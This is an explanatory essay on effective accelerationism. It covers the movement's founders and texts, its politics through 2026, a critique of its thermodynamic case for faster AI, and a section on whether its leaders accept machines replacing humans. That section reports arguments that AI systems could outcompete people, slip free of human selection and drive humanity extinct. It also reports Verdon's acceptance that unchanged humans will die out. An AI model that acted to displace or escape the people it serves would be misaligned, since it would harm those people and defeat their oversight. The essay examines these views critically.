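# Effective accelerationism and the embrace of post-human intelligence

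## What is effective accelerationism, and who set it out?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose followers want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos, launched it in 2022 with a handful of other pseudonymous writers. By the end of 2023, prominent Silicon Valley investors had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and by 2026 American journalists were calling the president's AI policy "accelerationist".

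The movement's writers borrow some of the following ideas and attack others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists also hold to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics. Longtermists have special reason to fear existential risk, the risk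 of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Many effective altruists work on AI safety because they think advanced AI poses such a risk.

The name "effective accelerationism" combines effective altruism with accelerationism, an older school of thought about capitalism, as a joke at the altruists' expense. The joke reflects a real disagreement about money. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Jezos dismissed charity as a waste because a charity, unlike a corporation, does not sustain itself and grow, and told readers to invest in startups instead.

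### The founders' texts

The movement grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat feature. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes how Verdon and a few other users began holding them early in the Covid pandemic. Many of these users worked for large technology companies and found their employers timid. They also resented the shame that a decade of public criticism had attached to working in tech. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," Verdon recalled thinking.

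In May 2022 Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a tweet, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The earliest known document, a newsletter by the four accounts BasedBeffJezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, dates from the same month. The launch gave the conversations a name and invited others to join, but it left the doctrine unclear, and several Twitter users asked what on earth e/acc was.

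Two months later Jezos and bayeslord referred readers to "the original post by Swarthy", another pseudonym, and to recent posts by bayeslord. The early record is unclear, but Swarthy's post was online by 2 June 2022, so it may be the May newsletter. Bayeslord's importance is clearer, because bayeslord co-wrote the text that developed the slogan into a theory.

That text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (hereafter the *Notes*), appeared on 10 July 2022. In it, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view of the movement, in bullet points they described as quickly put together. It remains the movement's fullest theoretical statement. The *Notes* opens with a claim from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, the energy that can do useful work. Jezos and bayeslord then argue that people form "meta-organisms",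 such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and that in a capitalist economy the resources tend to go to those useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is itself "a form of intelligence". They add, almost in passing, that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the flesh in which minds have so far run.

Their case against regulation follows from the same picture. Jezos and bayeslord argue that officials see only part of a society, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that officials reason with simple models of a chaotic system. Corruption at the top, they say, also spreads to everything below. Even a government that could observe everyone would fail, in their view, because it would still have to reduce the system to models that humans can understand. They conclude that the market should find the uses for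 new technologies. Much of this is Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, restated in the vocabulary of control engineering. It is a much stronger argument against a ministry that tries to run an economy than against a rule that a company must test a model before release, because such a rule does not involve planning the economy.

### Nick Land's machine, made friendly

In a footnote, Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher and a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land saw capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and can break through its own limits if people intensify it. He expected this to end badly for the human species and, according to Mother Jones, welcomed the destruction. "Modernity invented the future, but that's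 all over," he wrote in 1995, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. Land later turned against democracy and started the Dark Enlightenment, a school of thought that found readers in the technology industry.

Like Land, the founders of e/acc look forward to a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which markets and machines are supposedly heading as each speeds up the other. But where Land saw dissolution, they expect "greater and smarter civilizations", and they treat the spread of conscious life through the universe as a good worth working for, which leaves open whether that life would be human. Older accelerationists noticed the change. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by one of them, reports that many immediately saw e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism", a description not meant as praise.

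Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in the same direction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on the firm's website on 16 October 2023, brought these ideas to a large audience. Andreessen uses Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, but insists that the machine is "not anti-human" and that it "serves us". His closing list of "patron saints" includes Land, Jezos, bayeslord, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol.

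Most of the manifesto consists of short sentences that begin "We believe". Andreessen writes that growth is progress, that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that markets discover what no central planner could know. He argues that AI will cure diseases and prevent accidents, so slowing it down would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He also lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle.

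404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treats Andreessen's manifesto as the formal statement of a position that people such as Jezos already held. That is fair for the politics but not for the theory, because Andreessen leaves out the thermodynamics. He describes energy as something people need for light, warmth and wealth, and he hopes abundance will allow the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, on this planet and others. A reader could agree with the whole manifesto and still find the founders' indifference to biology repellent.

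Many who took up the label seem to have meant something even vaguer. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote that "technological optimism is at the core of e/acc" and called the movement nonpartisan. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, its followers split about evenly between left and right. Jezos has called e/acc a "meta philosophy", and Asparouhova judged that the movement was clearer about what it opposed than what it supported.

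### The programme and the Kardashev scale

Verdon says the largest aim of effective accelerationism is to climb the "Kardashev gradient". In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much power they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation commands all the power available on its planet, a Type II the output of its star, and a Type III the output of its galaxy.

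Humanity is not close to Type I. It uses roughly 12 trillion watts, which by Toby Ord's figure is about a ten-thousandth of the planet's capacity. That capacity is therefore around 120 quadrillion watts, which humanity would take some 465 years to reach if its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than three billion times the planet's capacity, and a large galaxy gives off about a hundred billion times more than the Sun. Andreessen proposes to raise everyone to the energy consumption of the rich world and then to multiply that by a thousand. Even without the first step, a thousandfold increase would bring humanity to a tenth of Type I.

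Accelerationists want AI companies to build AGI quickly because they regard it as the means of making this climb. They also want many competing systems in many hands. Verdon and others hold that AGIs competing in a market will serve people better than one controlled by a government or a single company, and they fear a monopoly on AI more than AI itself. Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) asks in its title whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. Accelerationists also oppose regulation because they expect it to favour the large firms that can afford to comply.

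### From pseudonym to public figure

The movement became widely known in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Many commentators described this as a struggle between cautious board members with links to effective altruism and people who wanted to move faster. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dates the mainstream use of the phrase "effective accelerationism" to this episode, and calls both effective altruism and effective accelerationism "a thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses.

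On 1 December, Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Jezos account, against his wishes. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match, and Forbes defended publication as in the public interest. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google, where he contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, the company's software for quantum machine learning. Mollman (2023) reported that month, in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, that Verdon had begun to give interviews under his own name.

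Verdon and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic in 2022 to make a new kind of chip for AI, and in December 2023 they announced $14.1 million of seed funding. The chips use probabilistic bits, which fluctuate between 0 and 1 with odds that the designer can set, instead of holding a definite value as ordinary bits do. This suits programs that need many random samples. Both of the movement's best-known advocates stand to gain from faster AI development, because Verdon hopes to sell the hardware and Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies.

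By then e/acc had expanded beyond AI. DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, reports that some of its leaders were campaigning for cryptocurrencies or nuclear fusion, and that officials in Washington were warning about its influence. Altman had joked in reply to one of Jezos's posts, "you cannot out-accelerate me".

### After the 2024 election

Donald Trump's return to office gave accelerationists a government that shared their dislike of AI rules. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vice President JD Vance's declaration in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That July, Trump signed an AI Action Plan at an event co-hosted by the technology investors' podcast "All-In". Fortune (2025) called the day a "victory lap" for AI accelerationists. When Trump issued an executive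 order against state AI laws in December, the blog post *Effective Accelerationism Has Joined the Culture War* concluded that e/acc had "found its way inside the White House".

The evidence that e/acc shaped Trump's AI policy is weaker than it looks. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, gives most of the credit for the policy to David Sacks, an "All-In" co-host who was Trump's AI adviser for the first year and now co-chairs the president's science council. By Basu's account, Sacks built the policy on moving fast, clearing away regulation, and treating China as the main threat. A nationalist could support all of this without any view about entropy or the destiny of consciousness. The most direct personal link to e/acc is Andreessen, who also sits on the council.

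The administration did not hold steadily to acceleration either. In May 2026 the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that the planned 90-day review was far too long, and Trump weakened the plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining in June that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. 404 Media called Trump a "decel", the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow down.

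In September the sides switched positions. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies, including Altman, called for a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused and dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "hoax". The Department of War also took aim at effective altruism, the accelerationists' favourite opponent, by posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

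By then, e/acc had lost much of its following. According to *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the movement is "for the most part, dead" and is hardly mentioned on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. That is a slight overstatement, since Verdon still runs Extropic and still argues the case in public. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), from April, he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

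The broader accelerationist camp has more money than popular support. Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million, meant to punish candidates in the 2026 midterm elections who favoured tougher rules. Yet *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that by early October industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

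## How does effective accelerationism argue from physics to faster AI, and does the argument hold?

Rearranged as an argument, the bullet points of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* come to this:

1. When an outside energy source drives matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord take this idea, dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
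2. Life arose from this tendency. Evolution is a special case of it, and intelligence is a faster version that lets organisms spot useful patterns in their surroundings.
3. Companies, states and civilisations are larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism is how they adapt.
4. Variety and competition speed up adaptation, and central control suppresses both.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and accelerate technology, AI above all, because greater intelligence finds and uses more energy.

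Only the argument's first claim comes from physics, and each later claim needs its own support. But Verdon has not dropped the physics. Hsu's July 2026 podcast interview with him, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, devotes almost 23 minutes to his "physics framework".

### Entropy, free energy and the Crooks relation

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. A gas spread through a box has more entropy than the same gas squeezed into one corner, because its molecules can be spread out in far more ways. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

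Free energy, or usable energy, became important with the steam engine. In 1824, the French military engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the largest share of heat that any engine could turn into work (Quanta Magazine, 2024). An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. Living things also run on free energy, from sunlight or food, and their waste heat raises the entropy of their surroundings.

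In 1999 Gavin Crooks found an exact rule for how much likelier a process is than the same process run backwards:

P(process) / P(time-reversed process) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant, and e is about 2.718. If a process produces 10 units, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ten units is a tiny amount, roughly half of what a cell releases when it splits one molecule of ATP, its fuel. The LessWrong user dr_s, whose essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* is the most thorough critique of e/acc's physics, gives the example of a billiard shot. A rolling ball with one joule of energy produces more than 10²⁰ units as friction stops it, so nobody will ever see the cloth return that energy and set the ball rolling.

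Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. Crooks did derive an exponential relationship, but it compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. Their conclusion requires a comparison between a living world and a dead one.

Suppose, for example, that a pond can turn into either algae or sludge, and that the change produces 10 units of entropy for algae and 5 for sludge. By Crooks's rule, the change to algae is 22,000 times likelier than its reverse, and the change to sludge is 148 times likelier than its reverse. Suppose also that the chance of reversal is one in a billion for algae and one in ten thousand for sludge. The pond then has a 0.002 per cent chance of becoming algae and a 1.5 per cent chance of becoming sludge, which makes sludge nearly 700 times likelier even though it dissipates half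 as much.

The argument's stated source, the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", combines separate results under one name. Chris Jarzynski's 1997 equality relates the work done on a system over many trials to the difference in free energy between two states, and physicists can derive it from Crooks's relation. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older and applies near equilibrium, where physicists can use a system's random jitter to predict how it will respond to a small push. None of these results ranks possible futures by how much free energy they consume.

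### England's equation

England did try to compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, imagined a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath while an outside force does work on it. They took two possible outcomes, wrote a Crooks-type relation for each, and divided one by the other. The logarithm of the relative odds came out as a sum of four terms:

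- Internal entropy favours disordered outcomes, because there are more ways to be disordered.
- Reversibility favours outcomes from which the system could easily return. This sounds backwards, but a low mountain pass makes the journey easier in both directions.
- Average dissipation favours outcomes that release more heat, on average, while they form.
- Fluctuation counts against outcomes whose dissipation varies widely from one possible history to another.

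Average dissipation is the only term that supports e/acc's argument, and the other terms can outweigh it. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising average dissipation alone does not predict the likely result. The version published in Physical Review X (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) replaces internal entropy with distance from thermal equilibrium, which also tends to count against elaborate structures such as living things.

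Perunov and colleagues' simplest model shows when dissipation determines which outcome is more likely. A particle sits in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on either side, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then makes the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand position rise and fall together. If the barriers start at 10 units of thermal energy, a leftward hop at the most favourable moment releases 5 units of heat and is about 150 times as likely as a rightward hop, which releases none. But they designed the model so that disorder and the odds of return were the same on both sides, which is not the case in a real pond or on a real planet.

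The mechanism behind the theory is plausible. Energy from outside can push matter over a barrier, and if that energy then escapes as heat, it cannot push the matter back. Some arrangements of matter absorb more of the energy than others, just as a wine glass vibrates strongly at one pitch. Over time, the way matter is arranged can therefore come to reflect the energy source that has been driving it.

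Even so, we can infer little about what something will do from the heat released while it formed. England made this point in 2015, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. He wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", and concluded that dissipation need not keep rising. He later helped develop a different principle, "low rattling", which holds that matter driven by an outside force tends to settle where that force jostles it least. *Emergent order from mixed chaos at low temperature* (2025) cites this later work.

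England does not seem to have commented publicly on e/acc, but he has objected to how a Dan Brown novel used his work. He wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Brown had misunderstood its implications for religion, according to Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*. E/acc also relies on the word "consciousness", which England avoids as too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016).

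### Trees, planets and black holes

dr_s finds no error in England's derivation but doubts that anyone can use it to predict life. To compare a living planet with a dead one, a physicist would need the odds of each reverting to its earlier state. Nobody can estimate those without working through the planet's chemistry in detail, which is the labour that a general law ought to save.

Life may not even dissipate much more energy than lifeless matter. A tree stores some sunlight as sugar, and that energy becomes heat when the tree burns the sugar or the wood rots. Bare soil turns the same sunlight into heat at once. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* objected that a tree still dissipates more. dr_s replied that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil, and that a dark solar panel wired to a heater could probably dissipate more than the tree.

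Mercury, dr_s's example, receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit, but its radius is only 0.38 of the Earth's. The total sunlight it receives therefore varies between about two-thirds and one and a half times the Earth's, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life. This refutes the idea that a large flow of energy is enough to produce life, but not England's argument, because his equation compares two futures of one system rather than two planets with different chemistry.

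Another reader offered a better defence of the theory, using the example of a box of air a hundred metres above the ground. Sunlight passes through the box almost untouched, so a structure that caught the light would greatly increase dissipation inside it, whatever happened to the light lower down. England's theory could therefore favour structure there. But this defence depends on choosing a small region, while Jezos and bayeslord make a claim about the whole universe.

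The universe as a whole does not meet the theory's conditions. England assumes an outside source that does work on the system, as the Sun does on the Earth. So far as anyone knows, the universe has no such source, and its usable energy can only decrease. Jezos and bayeslord could apply the argument to planets and galaxies instead, which do have outside sources, but they would then face the problem of black holes.

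Even if the universe had the goal of producing entropy, life would be a poor means to it, because black holes produce far more. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, and supermassive black holes hold more than twenty orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. dr_s calculates that feeding nutrients to bacteria never produces as much entropy as dropping the same mass into a black hole left by a dead star. In a comment, dr_s also imagines a civilisation that uses the Milky Way's entire energy output and stops two black holes, each of three solar masses, from merging. dr_s estimates that this would forgo more entropy than the civilisation produces in three trillion years. That looks too high. With a galactic output of 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the figure is closer to 50 billion years, but this is still more than three times the age of the universe, so the correction doesn't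 change the conclusion.

### What does effective accelerationism want more of?

Accelerationists can fairly reply that none of them wants to drop the galaxy into black holes. In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord also write of matter that uses energy for its own "preservation and replication", and of converting free energy into "utility at grander and grander scales". On this reading, entropy is only a by-product of the useful work that matters.

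This view is more sensible, but it gives up the support of physics. Physicists can measure entropy and free energy, whereas "utility" depends on what someone wants. The goals of maximising thought and maximising entropy also conflict. A chip that does the same calculation with a tenth of the energy gives more thought per joule and produces less entropy. A civilisation that wanted as much thinking as possible would use its free energy carefully instead of burning it to produce entropy. A commenter on dr_s's essay compares praising a civilisation for the energy it uses to praising programmers for the number of lines they write.

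Verdon may ultimately value consciousness. According to a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he holds that a world with less consciousness is worth less than a world with more. That is a recognisable moral position, and energy use could be a rough guide to how much consciousness a civilisation contains, since more energy can usually support more minds. But it is too rough for choosing between futures, because two civilisations at the same point on the Kardashev scale could contain equal amounts of consciousness, happy in one and miserable in the other.

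### From evolution to markets

Chemistry World's *Molecules react to their environment* points out that "adaptation" can mean either the gradual fitting of living things to their surroundings by natural selection or the immediate physical response of matter to changing conditions. Jezos and bayeslord treat natural selection as a special case of the physical process. Perunov and colleagues are more careful. Their argument doesn't use reproduction, and their 2016 version offers only "a possible analogy" with evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and sometimes that means using very little energy. Bacterial spores, for example, can survive for many years with almost no metabolism.

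The step from organisms to companies is even less rigorous. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, notes that growing economies have always used more energy overall, even as they became more efficient, and that this fits England's picture "at least crudely". He answers "Who knows" to the question of whether a general physical principle lies behind the pattern. But Britain's energy use has fallen by more than a quarter since 2005 while its economy has grown, although part of the fall came from buying more manufactured goods abroad. Economists can already use prices and profits to explain why firms compete and grow, and nobody has shown that thermodynamics improves on their explanation.

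To argue that competition is beneficial, Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as the rule that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Fisher's theorem actually covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from natural selection acting on gene frequencies, with the environment held fixed. That part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes and that offspring reliably inherit. Variation that offspring do not inherit contributes nothing. Average fitness can still fall overall because of harmful mutations, a worsening climate or the population's own effect on its surroundings.

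Suppose that half of a population grows at 1 per cent a year and half at 3 per cent, and that offspring inherit their parents' rate. The average growth rate is 2 per cent and the variance is 0.0001, so the average begins to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year. As the faster type takes over, selection shrinks the variance that drives this rise towards zero, and the average stops rising.

In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher known as roon raised a similar objection with Verdon, that one superior replicator could take almost everything. Verdon cannot answer this objection with Fisher's theorem. If the ratio of one AI system's share to everyone else's combined share doubled each month, the system would go from 1 per cent of the total to 99 per cent in about 13 months.

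Ecology supports Verdon's position better. Whales and phytoplankton share the ocean because they live in different ways, and AI systems might specialise too. That would depend on how general the best system was, how cheaply its owner could copy it, and whether rivals could catch up. Accelerationists who want many competitors to survive may need someone to break up monopolies, which is a form of market intervention.

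Their case against central control has a similar gap. Fitness for a company means survival and profit, and a factory that dumps its waste in a river may be fitter than one that treats it first. A rule against dumping changes which companies succeed, but they can still try many ways of complying. In a side note, Jezos and bayeslord welcome an "archipelago" of network states, online communities with their own governments, that would compete for members and capital. By the same logic, it is useful for countries to try different AI rules, including strict ones.

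Effective accelerationists have a stronger argument when they warn that officials cannot forecast a chaotic system, since many regulations have had effects that nobody foresaw. But people can manage a system without forecasting it in detail. Engineers, for example, build flood defences without knowing when the next flood will come. The same uncertainty also applies to acceleration, because expecting faster AI to produce a better civilisation is a forecast about the same chaotic system. People can learn by trial and error instead, but only if they survive their mistakes.

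### From what nature favours to what people should do

Even if Jezos and bayeslord were right about the physics, it would only describe what tends to happen, and they would still need a reason to want it. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic says accelerationists commit the naturalistic fallacy by inferring that something is good because it is natural. According to this critic, accelerationists answer that it is pointless to fight the universe because it will win.

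That answer contradicts e/acc's own claim that regulators can slow acceleration down. As dr_s observes, someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If acceleration were inevitable in the same way, nobody would need a movement to promote it, and regulators could not harm it. But people do have a choice if regulators can slow it down, and they need reasons for making that choice. Nature also "favoured" high infant mortality for most of human history, which did not make it good. A reader of the *Notes* made a similar point by imagining a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will return nutrients to the soil.

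Accelerationists have a better argument if they drop the appeal to the universe's will and argue from competition. Whatever people value, they need energy and security to protect it. Societies that turn down powerful technologies tend to lose influence to those that adopt them, and their values may disappear too. "Accelerate or Die", the title of one chapter in Hsu's interview, would be a good slogan for this argument. The argument has some historical support, since industrial states in the nineteenth century conquered or coerced much of the world that had not industrialised.

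But this is a reason to keep up with rivals, which is a much weaker demand than going as fast as possible. It is also a weaker reason when rivals can agree on limits, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did in 1963 when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. And building a superior replicator does not protect a society's values if the replicator does not share them. According to the comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, the main dispute is whether markets by themselves will align AI with what people want. Settling this would require knowing how AI systems behave when companies compete to build and sell them, and England's equation is irrelevant to that.

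## Does effective accelerationism accept that machines may replace humans?

Critics accuse effective accelerationists of welcoming human extinction, and accelerationists reply that they only want civilisation to grow. Both sides often run together four claims:

1. Minds can exist in non-biological material, such as computer chips.
2. Post-human minds, which would succeed or greatly surpass present humans, would be good.
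3. It would be acceptable for such minds to replace humans.
4. People should hasten the replacement, even at the cost of human lives.

Someone who accepts one of these claims need not accept the next. A person can believe that a computer could be conscious and still dread the prospect, or welcome machine minds alongside humans without wanting them to replace us. Accepting replacement is also different from working for it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes a group in Silicon Valley, including the Google co-founder Larry Page, who are not bothered by the thought of posthuman beings replacing humans, and reports that some of them hope to bring this about.

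### Minds beyond biology

Jezos and bayeslord hold that minds can exist outside biology and that it would be good if they did. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate, which assumes that intelligence can run on something else. They add that "parts of e/acc", including Verdon, are post-humanists, which leaves other followers free to disagree.

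Their practical reason is space travel. To spread to the stars, they write, consciousness "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates", meaning moved from brains into machines. The distances make this plausible. A probe moving at Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres a second would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and a machine could switch itself off for the journey. But although this is a reason to send machines to the stars, it gives the people who stay on Earth no reason to let machines replace them.

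Jezos and bayeslord also recommend working directly on the technologies that would hasten this move to post-human minds. They never mention sacrificing human lives to achieve it, but they don't make human survival a condition either. They want to preserve the "very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", and a galaxy inhabited only by machines could fit that description.

Their moral case rests partly on an analogy with geocentrism. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and predict that people will come to see such views as we now see geocentrism. Verdon was still making the comparison in July 2026, when he told Hsu that faulting e/acc for not being human-centred enough is like yelling at Galileo. But geocentrism was a mistake about where the Earth is, while caring most about humans need not involve any mistake. Someone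 can agree that human intelligence is one point in a huge space of possible minds and still care most about humans, just as astronomers accepted that the Earth is not the centre of the solar system without concluding that its destruction would matter less.

The other analogy is with evolution. Jezos and bayeslord argue that human civilisation would never have appeared if every species in our ancestry had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". That may be true, but even if we are glad to exist, that gave our ancestors no reason to want to disappear. A fork also doesn't always end the older branch. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor and both are still here, whereas the Neanderthals died out within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. The analogy doesn't establish whether humans would survive alongside machines or die out.

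### What Verdon promises humans

Elsewhere the founders set goals that would benefit humans. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman read out the goals of another e/acc post in December 2023. Besides more energy and AGI, they were to "increase human flourishing" through growth in population and the economy, and to develop space transport "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth". Verdon also spoke in the interview of a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. The founders are unlikely to want humans gone if they also want the population to grow.

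When Fridman asked whether he worried that AI would replace humans, Verdon said that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones. He said AI with no biological anchor would exist alongside them. He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves", because many workers might be AIs, but he expected humans to gain from the faster growth.

Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could drive humans extinct. Verdon answered that the market selects AIs, because companies keep running the systems that people find useful. He said the systems should therefore become more obliging over time, as wolves did when people turned them into dogs.

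However, domestication works only while the breeder is in charge. If AI-run companies came to buy mainly from each other, they would reward whatever suited them, and the systems that survived would no longer need to be useful to people. Verdon told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information "leads to maximal growth". If that arrangement has no people in it, his theory predicts a world without people. He answered this only tentatively, saying that humans plus AI is a powerful combination and that it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would win out over it.

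In 2026 Hsu put the objection more bluntly, asking what Verdon would tell people who are wedded to their "ape body" and for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood them, because creatures with no urge to pass on their genes leave no descendants. But he urged people to look impartially at all the competing forms of life. He wanted a "substrate-agnostic" morality, and he was interested both in how human culture could come to support the persistence of machines and in how to make machines serve human wishes.

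Verdon then said that people who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out". They can instead change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines. Purely synthetic minds will also exist, in his view, perhaps in a halo of computers around the Sun. He expects all of this to happen and says he is "at peace" with it.

This is the closest he comes in either interview to accepting replacement. It does not amount to wanting to sacrifice anyone, and in the same answer he said people should avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". He also has hopes for biology. He told Hsu that e/acc "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind", and pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts while a leading AI model needs orders of magnitude more. He would like people to engineer their own genes for life on Mars, since natural selection could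 adapt them only by letting most of them suffer and die.

Verdon's position has moved a little since 2022. In the *Notes*, consciousness has to leave biology to reach the stars, while in both interviews augmented humans have a future alongside machines. He changed less between the interviews. In 2026 he was blunter about the fate of people who do not change and more interested in what humans owe machines, though he had already asked Fridman why free speech should be only for "biological intelligences". The only change of mind he announced to Hsu was about government. He used to want "pure decentralization" but now thinks a little control from the top is useful.

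### The dispute over what Verdon believes

Some critics think Verdon accepts much more than this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in December 2023 that Verdon supports actions he himself expects to kill everyone, and that he would consider this a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, doubted that he and Verdon had anything to debate. He thought they expected the same outcome, which Verdon called good and he called terrible.

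Verdon's interview with Fridman that month does not fit this reading. He predicted that customers would reward reliable AI and that people would prosper alongside it, which Yudkowsky does not expect. He also said that when he asks worried people to trace the events leading to doom, he usually finds a highly unlikely step. Unless Verdon was insincere, he and Yudkowsky disagree about the facts as well as values.

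Verdon's defenders call his trust in markets "alignment by default", because companies have a commercial reason to keep their customers alive. They add that someone who values consciousness would count a massacre as a loss. One defender accepts that if an asteroid killed everyone, or if people stopped having enough children, an accelerationist would be glad for AI to survive. Many people who love humanity could agree, since the machines in these scenarios do not displace anyone.

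But valuing consciousness protects humans only while they hold a large share of it. Suppose 80 billion machines, each as conscious as a person, replaced 8 billion people. There would be ten times as much consciousness, and anyone who cared only about the total would have to call this an improvement, even if the machines had killed the people. To avoid that conclusion, Verdon needs another principle, such as a right not to be killed, and he cannot get one from thermodynamics.

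He may well hold such a principle. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, an account of Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, Mowshowitz notes that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy are not the only things he values for their own sake. Mowshowitz mainly complains that Verdon alternates between reasonable and extreme claims, so listeners cannot tell which he would stand by. Verdon has partly explained this, telling Hsu that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" and that he deliberately took the position opposite to the prevailing one to shift the debate. That makes the tweets poor evidence of what he believes, although they are what most of his followers read.

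Mowshowitz wrote that perhaps 15 per cent of people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorse the extreme view. He credits the figure to "surveys" without naming one or giving the number of respondents, so it can't be traced. The result would also depend heavily on the wording, since more people would probably agree that machines may one day succeed us than that everyone may die for it.

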